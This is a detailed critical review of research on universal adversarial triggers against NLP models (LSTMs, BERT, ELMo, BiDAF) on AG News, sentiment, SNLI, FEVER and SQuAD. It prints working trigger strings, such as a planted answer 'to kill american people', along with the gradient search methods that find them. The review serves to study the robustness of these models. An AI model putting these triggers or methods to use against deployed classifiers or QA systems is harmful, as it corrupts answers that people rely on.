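| 1 | 49.72 | 87.92 | 89.07 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 25.23 | 28.53 |
| 5 | 25.84 | 25.00 | 25.01 |

The word "abandonware", a term for old software that its owner no longer sells or supports, cut the plain LSTM's accuracy to 49.72%. With two words, "stellarators" and "non-OS", accuracy fell to 30.05%. All the attacks on this network pushed articles into the same class, Science/Technology.

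This explains why accuracy levels off at about 25%. A classifier that labels every article Science/Technology is right about the 1,900 articles that belong there and wrong about the other 5,700. An accuracy of 25% can therefore mean that the attack succeeded on every article it could have changed. Similarly, if adding "abandonware" left the labels of all the Science/Technology articles unchanged, it also left those of about a third of the other articles unchanged.

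Behjati and colleagues call 25% the minimum possible accuracy, which is true for a sequence that sends every text to one class. A sequence that also moved the real Science/Technology articles into other classes could reduce accuracy further, but they did not find one.

The abstract of their paper highlights the fall from 93% to 50% with a single word. This is the most favourable case for the attacker. The other two networks lost only about four or five percentage points to one word. The result also depends on where the word goes, as the plain LSTM's accuracy shows:

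| Words added | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.72 | 92.00 | 88.72 |
| 2 | 30.05 | 66.40 | 66.13 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 51.01 | 45.89 |
| 5 | 25.84 | 29.00 | 27.07 |
| 10 | 25.01 | 25.01 | 25.07 |

Behjati and colleagues conclude that the plain LSTM gives more importance to the beginning of a text. This is a little surprising, because the network classifies an article from its state after the last word, when the effect of the first words might be expected to have faded. The paper doesn't explain the result. The bidirectional network shows no such clear pattern. One word lowered accuracy more at the end (to 81.92%) than at the start (to 89.07%), while three words lowered it more at the start (to 28.53%) than at the end (to 34.36%).

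The results for longer sequences are more convincing. Three words at the start of the text were enough to ruin the accuracy of all three networks, and five were nearly enough for the plain LSTM wherever they were inserted. Three added words are still a small part of most news items in this dataset, each of which consists of a title and a short description.

### How much the search contributed

Behjati and colleagues tested whether unusual words confuse a classifier simply because they are out of place, by putting random words from the vocabulary in front of the articles. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, while five words from the search lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by more than 67 percentage points, so being out of place cannot alone account for the result.

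The comparison with random words doesn't show whether the attack needs gradients. Behjati and colleagues suggest that Science/Technology is an easy class to imitate because its articles contain many technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. If so, an attacker might do well by counting words in the training articles and picking those that occur almost only in that class. Behjati and colleagues did not test this method, which would have been a stronger baseline than random words and would have shown how far the attack depends on a simple link between words and labels.

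The targeted attacks support their explanation. The table gives the plain LSTM's accuracy when the attacker aimed at each class in turn.

| Words added | World | Sports | Business | Science/Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.94 | 79.15 | 84.76 | 55.65 |
| 3 | 42.07 | 69.18 | 51.67 | 26.80 |
| 5 | 36.94 | 46.00 | 31.06 | 25.14 |
| 10 | 31.76 | 37.98 | 27.27 | 26.45 |

Science/Technology was by far the easiest target, and Sports was the hardest for sequences of three or more words. These figures measure success only indirectly, because they count all misclassified articles, not only those assigned to the class the attacker wanted.

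The results also suggest that the search does not always find the best word. When Behjati and colleagues searched for one word that would push articles into Science/Technology, the word they found reduced accuracy to 55.65%. Their untargeted search also pushed articles into Science/Technology, but its word, "abandonware", reduced accuracy to 49.72%. The targeted search could have chosen the same word but apparently did not. It may have found a word that gave a lower average loss but changed fewer labels, or it may have got stuck before reaching a better word.

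Behjati and colleagues define an adversarial example as a text that a person would still put in its original class, but their ten-word sequence includes "astrobiology", "exobiology" and "tech", which is half the name of the target class. Someone reading those ten words in front of a football report would probably still call it sports news, but the researchers did not test this with human readers. They also did not exclude words that clearly belong to another class.

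### A starting accuracy that looks too high

Behjati and colleagues tested the plain LSTM on one other dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the treebank in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, split them into 215,154 phrases, and had three people rate each phrase. Researchers usually sort the ratings into five classes, from very negative to very positive. An easier version leaves out neutral sentences and has only two classes, positive and negative.

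Behjati and colleagues, who describe the five-class version, report that the LSTM was 91.6% accurate on unaltered sentences. Adding one word at the start reduced this to 44.6%, three words to 23.26% and five words to 21.06%.

The first of these figures, 91.6%, is implausible for five classes. In *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) trained a plain LSTM on the same dataset, and it averaged 46.4% with five classes and 84.9% with two. BERT is a much more capable model, but its large version reached only 55.5% with five classes in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha, 2019). Testing on all the short phrases as well makes the task easier, because most of them are neutral, but even then the paper's best result was 84.2%.

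Behjati and colleagues may have used the two-class version by mistake, which would make the starting accuracy of 91.6% less strange but would not fit the final one. A sequence that pushes every sentence into one class leaves an accuracy of about 50% with two equal classes and about 20% with five, and the reported accuracy ended near 20%. The 91.6% may instead be the accuracy on sentences from the LSTM's own training data, but the paper does not say so, and there is no way to tell from the published figures.

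The reported fall of 70 percentage points is therefore not reliable. If the LSTM had started at 46.4%, as Tai and colleagues' did, the same end point would mean a fall of about 25 points. Behjati and colleagues report 44.6% accuracy after adding one word, which is roughly what an ordinary LSTM achieves with no attack. The AG News results don't have this problem, because their starting accuracy of about 93% is only slightly above 92.36%, the best result in the 2015 paper that introduced the dataset.

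### Three words in front of a film review

Wallace and colleagues used the two-class version of the treebank. Their main target was a bidirectional LSTM with pretrained word vectors, which they identified as word2vec in the main text but as GloVe in the appendix. The model labelled 86.4% of sentences correctly, close to the 87.5% that Tai and colleagues reported for a similar network. The researchers searched for triggers on one part of the dataset and measured their effect on sentences from another.

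They ran one targeted attack to make the network label positive reviews negative, and another to do the reverse. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews reduced accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%.

These figures are easier to interpret than overall accuracy on AG News because Wallace and colleagues measured each trigger only on reviews that it was meant to change. A perfect trigger would therefore reduce accuracy to zero. With these triggers added, the classifier still correctly labeled more than a quarter of the positive reviews and almost a quarter of the negative ones, as one would expect from an attack designed to work well on average.

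Longer triggers worked better, with diminishing returns. The first word lowered accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 percentage points, to 46%. The next two words together lowered it by about 17 more points, and the following seven by only 16, to 13%. An attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous therefore loses relatively little by using a short trigger.

One word did far more damage here than it did to the bidirectional network on AG News. This may be partly because the treebank consists of single sentences, so one word makes up a larger share of each text. The tasks, networks and search methods also differ, so the comparison cannot show that one search method is better.

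### The ban on sentiment words

Without restrictions, the search could make a negative review look positive by adding real praise, such as "amazing". Wallace and colleagues call such triggers degenerate. They barred the search from using any word on a published list of positive and negative opinion words.

The ban makes Wallace and colleagues' result harder to dismiss than the one on AG News, where the search could use "tech". None of the words in the two film-review triggers expresses an opinion. A person who read "zoning tapping fiennes" before "thoroughly delightful" would presumably be puzzled but not think the review was negative, though Wallace and colleagues did not test this on readers.

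A list of opinion words can't exclude words that are linked to opinions only in a particular dataset. Fiennes is the surname of two well-known actors, and Blutarsky is a character in the 1978 comedy *Animal House*. Either name, or the word "comedy", could be an artefact that the classifier picked up from the training reviews. Wallace and colleagues checked for artefacts in other tasks, but they do not report how often these words appear with each label in the film reviews. They also give no results for random words in this experiment, a comparison that Behjati and colleagues did make.

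### Four characters against ELMo

The search needs a fixed table of vectors to choose from. A model based on ELMo has no such table for words, because the vector for a candidate trigger word depends on the review that follows it.

Wallace and colleagues solved this by working with individual characters. ELMo builds each word from its characters, and every character has a fixed embedding. They put a made-up four-character word at the start of each review and searched for the best characters, beginning with "aaaa". They allowed only ordinary keyboard characters and excluded the special symbols that mark the beginning and end of a word. The search used a shortlist of 20 characters and kept the three best versions of the word at each step.

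For positive reviews, the search found the string `u^{b`, which reduced the model's accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. For negative reviews, it found `m&s~`, which reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 52.2%. Three-word triggers had reduced the other network's accuracy more, but a fairer comparison is with a single-word trigger, which had left that network with 46% accuracy on positive reviews. By that measure, ELMo offered little extra protection, even though it had made the model somewhat more accurate on normal text.

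These strings contain no opinion and are unlikely to have appeared in the training reviews, so a learned link between a real word and a label seems a less likely explanation here than for "fiennes" or "comedy". The weakness probably lies in how ELMo turns unfamiliar strings of characters into vectors, much as HotFlip's typos could greatly change a character-level model's vector for a word. However, a program could easily filter them out because they look nothing like English.

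### A perturbation that nobody can type

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that people can also spot the word triggers easily. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, later searched for phrases closer to natural English. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that the words found by Behjati and colleagues were unlikely to preserve the text's grammar or meaning. They returned to the approach used for images and looked for a negligibly small change.

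An image perturbation has a fixed size, but texts vary in length. Gao and Oates therefore looked for one small vector $\delta$ and added it to the embedding of every token in every text:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i + \delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_i + \delta$ is a text in which each token's embedding has moved by $\delta$, and $L$ is the loss for the correct label. The condition limits the length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, which the researchers kept well below the typical length of an embedding. Since $\delta$ doesn't have to correspond to a word, the search is much simpler than the other two. It starts with $\delta = 0$, takes a gradient step for each batch of texts, and shrinks $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$.

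Gao and Oates attacked BERT on four tasks. On the two-class film reviews, its normal accuracy was 92.9%. A vector of length 0.1 reduced this to 82.3%, and one of length 0.2 reduced it to 58.5%, not far above guessing. A random vector of length 0.2 did not reduce accuracy, which was 93.1%. In a task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell sharply between lengths 0.15 and 0.2, from 84.4% to 49.9%.

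To check that the change was small, they compared each token's five nearest neighbours before and after moving it. For the film reviews, 83.5% of the neighbours were the same even when the shift had length 0.2, so each token stayed in roughly the same part of the embedding space. The damage probably comes from moving all the tokens in the same direction, so that the small shifts add up.

They also trained a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. This was less effective, reducing accuracy on the film reviews to 60.8%, compared with 58.5% for the single shared vector. In principle, separate vectors should be at least as effective, because they could all equal the shared one, but the search probably had too few examples of most tokens to train their vectors well. The shared vector is trained on every token in every text, and a tenth of the training data was enough to find a good one.

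Behjati et al. and Wallace et al. found words that anyone can copy and paste. To use $\delta$, an attacker must be able to change the embeddings inside the model, and someone with that much access has simpler ways to make the model fail. The experiment is better evidence of how BERT responds to small changes than of a practical threat.

Gao and Oates tried to turn the vector back into text. They found the word closest to each token's shifted position, then made one replacement per sentence, choosing the one that covered the greatest distance. Their examples come from a task in which BERT judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Changing "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed" switched BERT's answer from acceptable to unacceptable, which is correct because the new sentence is ungrammatical. They concede that many of the altered sentences are probably not acceptable English, and they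 give no success rate for the replacements.

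## Single words that break natural language inference

The film-review triggers did not show whether names such as "fiennes" and "blutarsky" worked because the classifier had picked up accidental links in its training data. Wallace and colleagues could examine this more closely in *natural language inference*, because other researchers had already documented such links in that task's best-known dataset. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

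The dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly between the labels. When other people relabelled a tenth of the pairs, their individual choices matched the majority label 89% of the time.

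The premise and the hypothesis always describe the same scene, so the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradicts the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean". Without this rule, both could be true, because there might be two boats.

### One word in front of the hypothesis

Wallace and colleagues attacked three models. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) described the first, DA, in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. DA matches words in one sentence with related words in the other, compares the matched parts and combines the results. In its basic form, it ignores word order. The second, ESIM, comes from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) and reads both sentences in order with LSTMs. Both used GloVe vectors. The third, DA-ELMo, was DA with ELMo vectors. The three models were between 84.7% and 86.8% accurate on unaltered sentence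 pairs.

The trigger was a single word at the start of the hypothesis. The search worked as it did for the film reviews, except that it averaged the gradients of DA and ESIM and tried the 40 best-scoring words on those two models. It did not use DA-ELMo. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the strongest triggers, with test pairs grouped by their correct label.

| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
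|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | "sad" | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | "sleeping" | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
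| Contradiction | "inspiring" | 78.00 | 65.83 | 70.56 |

The test set has roughly 3,300 entailment pairs, so an accuracy of 0.03% means ESIM got about one of them right. (The paper's abstract gives a fall from 89.94% to 0.55%, but neither figure appears in the detailed results.) No trigger for film reviews lowered accuracy nearly as far, even with ten words.

The triggers also pushed the models towards particular wrong labels. With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. With "championship", it labelled 98.40% of them neutral.

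Wallace and colleagues also describe accuracy on neutral pairs as nearly zero. This is true of ESIM with "nobody" but hardly true of DA-ELMo with "sleeping". Triggers were much less effective on contradictions, where the five best lowered accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA-ELMo.

### Words that give away the label

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on SNLI hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time. The classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) was right 67% of the time, and the one in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) reached 69%.

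Both groups trace this to the way crowdworkers wrote the captions. A quick way to contradict a caption is to say that nobody is there or that the person is asleep, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the premise describes. Many photos show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" often appears in contradictions. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral captions, they added details that the premise left out, often a reason or an adjective such as "sad". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, because the sample captions about dogs include "animals", "outdoors" and a reason for running.

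Gururangan and colleagues then tested DA and ESIM, the two architectures that Wallace and colleagues later attacked. On pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, DA was 92.4% accurate and ESIM 92.6%. On the rest, their accuracy was 69.4% and 71.3%, still far better than guessing, so both models must have used the premise to some extent.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

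*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would if the two were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. In one count by Poliak and colleagues, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions. If a third of all the text belongs to contradictions, the word is three times as common there as chance would predict, and its PMI with that label is ln 3, or 1.10.

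A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, would also score 1.10, even though one occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the count of every word with every label. The table shows the effect on Poliak and colleagues' counts, again assuming that the labels are equally common.

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
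|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" | 52 | 52 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| "sleeping" | 108 | 95 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| A word seen once | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Wallace and colleagues used the same adjustment to rank all the words in SNLI hypotheses, then checked where their triggers ranked. For contradiction, "nobody" ranked first, and all ten listed triggers were in the top 3%. Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were in the top 2%.

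The match was weaker for entailment. Five of those ten triggers, including "least" and "objects", were in the top 5%, but "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile and "environments" at the 31st. Some of the lower-ranked words may be rare, since the adjustment pulls the score of any rare word towards zero. The search may also have had few effective words to find, because hardly any word it tried could change another label to entailment.

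A high rank alone doesn't prove that the link in the data makes a trigger work, so Wallace and colleagues also tested words chosen by PMI instead of gradient search. They put words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with the training data can thus do almost as much damage by counting words as by computing gradients.

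Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, showed that an attacker can find triggers without access to the dataset. They started with a row of "the"s and used the model's gradients to change the words to maximize the model's confidence in a given label. About 400 of these artificial texts replaced the 9,000 real SNLI examples that the earlier method required. A one-word trigger found this way cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.95% to less than 0.6%. They, too, found that words closely tied to one label can serve as triggers, so the shortcuts a model learns from its data can apparently be recovered from the model itself.

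### Why contradictions are harder to flip

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. Word overlap is linked to entailment in SNLI, where, according to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equally common labels, about 96% of hypotheses made up entirely of premise words are therefore entailed.

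A universal trigger can't exploit this cue. To increase the overlap, the attacker would have to choose words from each premise, and a fixed trigger usually adds a word that the premise lacks. The results for DA fit this explanation. Without a trigger, DA mislabelled 5.10% of contradictions as entailments, and each of the five best triggers reduced that share. Nearly all the extra errors were neutral labels.

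Wallace and colleagues did not test the explanation, which they could have done by, for example, adding words copied from each premise. Logic may also be a factor. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about running dogs, and it still does with a stray word in front of it. Entailment is more fragile because one detail that the premise doesn't support is enough to break it. Even a model that reasoned perfectly might therefore change some of its entailment predictions when a word is added, but still predict contradictions correctly.

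### Transfer between models trained on the same data

DA-ELMo did at least as badly as the models used in the search, so the triggers transferred to a model whose gradients the search never used. Wallace and colleagues write that DA-ELMo's accuracy fell the most. That is true for entailments and contradictions, but ESIM's accuracy fell more on neutral pairs.

The triggers' success against DA-ELMo is much weaker evidence about why the models fail. DA-ELMo has the same architecture as one of the models used in the search and the same training data as both, so only its word vectors were new. Because "nobody" is a reliable sign of contradiction in SNLI, any model that learns well from SNLI is likely to learn that association, whatever its design. Words chosen purely by counting also worked, which again suggests that the failures come from the data.

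To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train DA on a dataset without these give-away words and try the same triggers. Poliak and colleagues examined ten datasets and found some possible candidates. On MPE, for instance, where people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing hypotheses, a hypothesis-only classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that all their models used the same dataset, and they leave cross-dataset triggers to future work.

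### Whether the model is wrong

An attack succeeds only if the original label is still correct. One SNLI example pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Adding the trigger "nobody" changes the hypothesis to "nobody Some men are playing a sport". A reader might ignore the added word, but might equally take the sentence to mean that nobody is playing, which would make "contradiction" the correct label. SNLI also allows captions that aren't full sentences, and "nobody" on its own would contradict any premise about people.

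The problem also affects triggers other than negations. "Sad" and "championship" add details that the premise does not mention, as crowdworkers did when they wrote neutral captions. If someone reads the altered hypothesis as being about sad men or a championship match, "neutral" is a reasonable label.

"Tv" is more convincing, since it is hard to see how the word could make the football hypothesis false. But it might still suggest an extra detail. Wallace and colleagues report only that DA no longer predicted "entailment", not which label it predicted instead, and they report no test with human readers. The near-zero accuracies therefore show that one word can control these models' answers, but not how many of those answers are wrong.

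*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) tests the effect of negation more cleanly by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. This introduces "not" without changing whether the hypothesis is true, so the correct label stays the same. The odd wording could also confuse people, but in a check of a similar addition, "and true is true", human labels matched the original ones 91% of the time.

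### Negations in fact-checking

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a fact-checking model in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*. The model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They trained the model, a version of RoBERTa, on the FEVER dataset, then searched for single tokens to put in front of claims. The three labels allow six kinds of targeted attack, such as changing "supports" to "refutes".

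The three best triggers for each kind of attack made 18 in all, and 8 of these were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Performance was measured with F1, which here is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for the labels, not the word-overlap score used for SQuAD. On supported claims, F1 fell from 0.938 without a trigger to 0.014 with the strongest one. The paper's text describes that trigger as a negation, but the detailed results show that it was "only". The strongest negation, "nothing", lowered F1 to 0.017.

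"Only" raises the same difficulty. Evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination supports the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", but not "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination". Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the best triggers probably succeed partly because they reverse the claim's meaning.

They therefore changed the search so that it also favoured words that preserve meaning. A second model estimates how similar two sentences are, and the search looks for the token $w$ that minimises

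$$(e_w - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a} L \;+\; (o_w - o_a)\cdot\nabla_{o_a} L'$$

The first term is the usual HotFlip estimate for replacing the current trigger $a$, where $L$ is the fact-checking model's loss for the wrong label. The second is the same estimate for the similarity model, which has its own embeddings $o$. Its loss $L'$ is lowest when the claim with the trigger is as similar as possible to the original. The researchers weighted the first loss 0.6 and the second 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting token.

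The table shows F1 for three of the six attacks and for all six together, averaged over the ten best triggers for each attack.

| Attack | No trigger | Ordinary search | Search that favours similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports to refutes | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supports to not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refutes to supports | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| All six | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |

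The attack that had been by far the strongest became much weaker, as one would expect if it had relied on changing the meaning. But the new search did not fully solve the problem, since its best trigger for turning "supports" into "refutes" was still "never", with an F1 of 0.048. Adding one negation to a long claim leaves most of the words unchanged, so a similarity model can rate the two versions as fairly similar even though their meanings are opposite.

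Atanasova and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write complete new claims containing trigger words, and asked people to label them. The fact-checking model's F1 was 0.534 on 156 claims written with triggers from the ordinary search, and 0.635 on another 156 written with triggers from the meaning-preserving search. For example, the model misclassified "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", a claim in ordinary English, although the evidence stated almost exactly that.

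The human labels make these figures better evidence of real mistakes than the results for bare triggers, but the first two annotators often disagreed about the correct label, and a third person had to decide. The researchers also report no results for claims that GPT-2 wrote without trigger words, so some of the fall in F1 may be due to how GPT-2 writes claims rather than to the triggers.

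## Planted answers in reading comprehension

Adding a word to the front of an SNLI hypothesis may change the correct label, but in reading comprehension an attacker can add text to a passage without changing the sentence that answers the question, as Jia and Liang did with their distractor sentences. Wallace and colleagues looked for a single string that would make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to every question of one type, such as "why" questions.

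They used SQuAD, the same dataset as Jia and Liang, in which each answer is a stretch of the passage, or *span*. The paper that introduced the dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), gives the example "What causes precipitation to fall?", where the correct span is "gravity". The dataset offers no list of options, so a model has to choose from all the spans in the passage. Adding text to the passage therefore adds possible answers.

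The main target was BiDAF. According to AllenNLP's *BiDAF*, which describes an open-source version, the model combines information from the question with each word of the passage, then computes one set of probabilities for where the answer starts and another for where it ends.

### Fixing the answer and searching for the words around it

The attacker first chooses an answer and keeps it fixed. Wallace and colleagues chose "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". The search then changes only the words around the answer, to minimise the average of

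$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(a) - \log p_{\text{end}}(b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the first and last words of the planted answer. If BiDAF gave each position a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 1.39.

The researchers ran the search on 2,000 questions held out from the training data, and kept the five best versions of the trigger at each step. One resulting trigger was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". They put the trigger in front of every passage and tested it on SQuAD's development set, because the official test set is not public.

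An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer exactly matched the planted one. Any other wrong answer, such as "trump", counted as a failure, so the success rates understate how many answers the triggers made wrong. The table shows the success rates for BiDAF, along with the results of adding the planted answer alone.

| Question | Number of questions | Planted answer alone | Full trigger |
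|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 |

The words surrounding the planted answer mattered most for "why" questions, where "to kill american people" alone fooled BiDAF on one question out of 155. They mattered least for "when" questions, where the date alone achieved almost two thirds of the full trigger's success rate.

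In one example passage, Nikola Tesla walked 8 to 10 miles a day for exercise. Adding a shortened trigger, "why how because to kill american people", changed the model's answer to "Why did he walk?" from "exercise" to the planted phrase, "to kill american people". The passage still contains the right answer, and the trigger does not mention Tesla. The mistake is clearer than most of those in the SNLI experiment, although Wallace and colleagues again did not test human readers.

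The researchers also replaced the planted answers without running a new search. "Bomb in the classroom" succeeded on 44.5% of "why" questions, "jeff dean" on 40.8% of "who" questions, "april 2015" on 45.3% of "when" questions and "los angeles" on 49.2% of "where" questions. Three of these rates are higher than those for the original answers. The paper does not specify whether the researchers used these triggers or a second set, described below, but all four rates are higher than those for the second set. People without access to a model could thus use a published trigger as a template, at least if they replace a name with a name or a date with a date.

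### Uneven transfer to three other models

Wallace and colleagues then tried the triggers on three models that the search had not used. One was QANet, which has a different architecture, based on convolution and self-attention. The other two were versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo vectors and one that also processes individual characters. To make the triggers less specific to one model, they trained a second BiDAF from a different random starting point and repeated the search on both together. The table gives success rates in percent.

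| Question | Text added | QANet | ELMo model | Character model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Answer alone | 3.2 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Why | Trigger (same from both searches) | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | Answer alone | 14.5 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Who | One-model trigger | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who | Two-model trigger | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When | Answer alone | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| When | One-model trigger | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
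| When | Two-model trigger | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where | Answer alone | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Where | One-model trigger | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Where | Two-model trigger | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

The triggers transferred unevenly to the ELMo model. The "why" trigger worked better on it than on the BiDAF model used in the search, even though the ELMo model was more accurate on normal questions. But the one-model "who" trigger succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

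Some of the apparent transfer comes mainly from the planted answer itself. On QANet, the one-model "when" trigger achieved 20.8% and the date alone achieved 19.2%, so the optimised words added only 1.6 percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues write that using two models improved transfer except on "why" questions, where the search found the same trigger. The table has two more exceptions. The two-model trigger did worse than the single-model trigger for "when" on the ELMo model, where its success rate fell below that of the bare date, and for "where" on the character model. It did better in the other seven cases, sometimes by a lot. For "where" on the ELMo model, the success rate rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. The two-model triggers were also less effective on the original BiDAF, where success on "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 34.4%.

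### Where the 72% figure comes from

In the paper's abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that triggers cause 72% of SQuAD's "why" questions to be answered "to kill american people". This is the best-known number from the experiment, but no trigger in the tables above comes close to it.

The figure comes from the ELMo model, after Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the trigger and queried the model to find the best shortened version. Removing the semicolon, the colon and the word "known" from "why how; known because: to kill american people" gave the version in the Tesla example. This raised the success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%, or from 77 to 113 of the 155 questions.

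The attacker reached 72% by repeatedly querying the ELMo model and using its answers, but did not need its gradients. Without those queries, the rate was 49.7%. The 72% therefore does not measure transfer to a model that the attacker cannot access.

The test also used only 155 questions, so the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way even if they were a random sample. The researchers do not say which questions they used to choose the deletions. If they used the same 155, the rate is somewhat inflated.

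The triggers worked best on "why" questions. On the ELMo model, shortened triggers had success rates of 51.3% for "where" questions and 42.8% for "when", but only 9.5% for "who". Removing any token made the triggers less effective on the original BiDAF, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the search had partly fitted the triggers to that model.

### Matching the answer to the question word

A "who" question asks for a person and a "when" question usually asks for a date, so a model can rule out most of a passage by looking for the right type of answer. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a shortcut that picks a span of the expected type close to important words from the question. One example question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several buildings with their dates, and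 the right dates come straight after the church's name, so a model can find them without working out what the passage says about construction.

A model can sometimes find the answer to a question from the expected answer type alone. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, give the example "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" BiDAF found the correct answer, November 2014, from the word "When" alone, because the passage contained no other date. Adding "january 2014" to such a passage would give the model a second date to choose from.

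To test how much the triggers depend on the question type, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". With the triggers added, BiDAF chose the planted answer for 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of the "why" questions. They conclude that the model is heavily biased towards the planted answer because that answer seems to fit the question type.

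"Who?" has no correct answer, so choosing Donald Trump over another person in the passage is not a mistake. The test shows that BiDAF chooses the planted answer over almost any other when the question gives no other clue. With full questions, it chose the planted answer less than half the time, so the rest of the question often led it to a different one. Wallace and colleagues also don't report results for shortened questions paired with the bare answer, so it is unclear how much of the 100% is due to the answer's type and how much to the words around it.

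They cite Sugawara and colleagues for the claim that predictions often stay the same when only the question word remains. That study's SQuAD results give limited support for "often". BiDAF answered 67.9% of full questions exactly right but only 7.0% when it saw just the first word, so its answer must have changed for at least 60.9% of the questions. Those figures cover all kinds of questions, though, including ones that start with "what", a word that barely narrows down the type of answer. Type matching probably influences BiDAF's choice strongly, but the model does much more than that.

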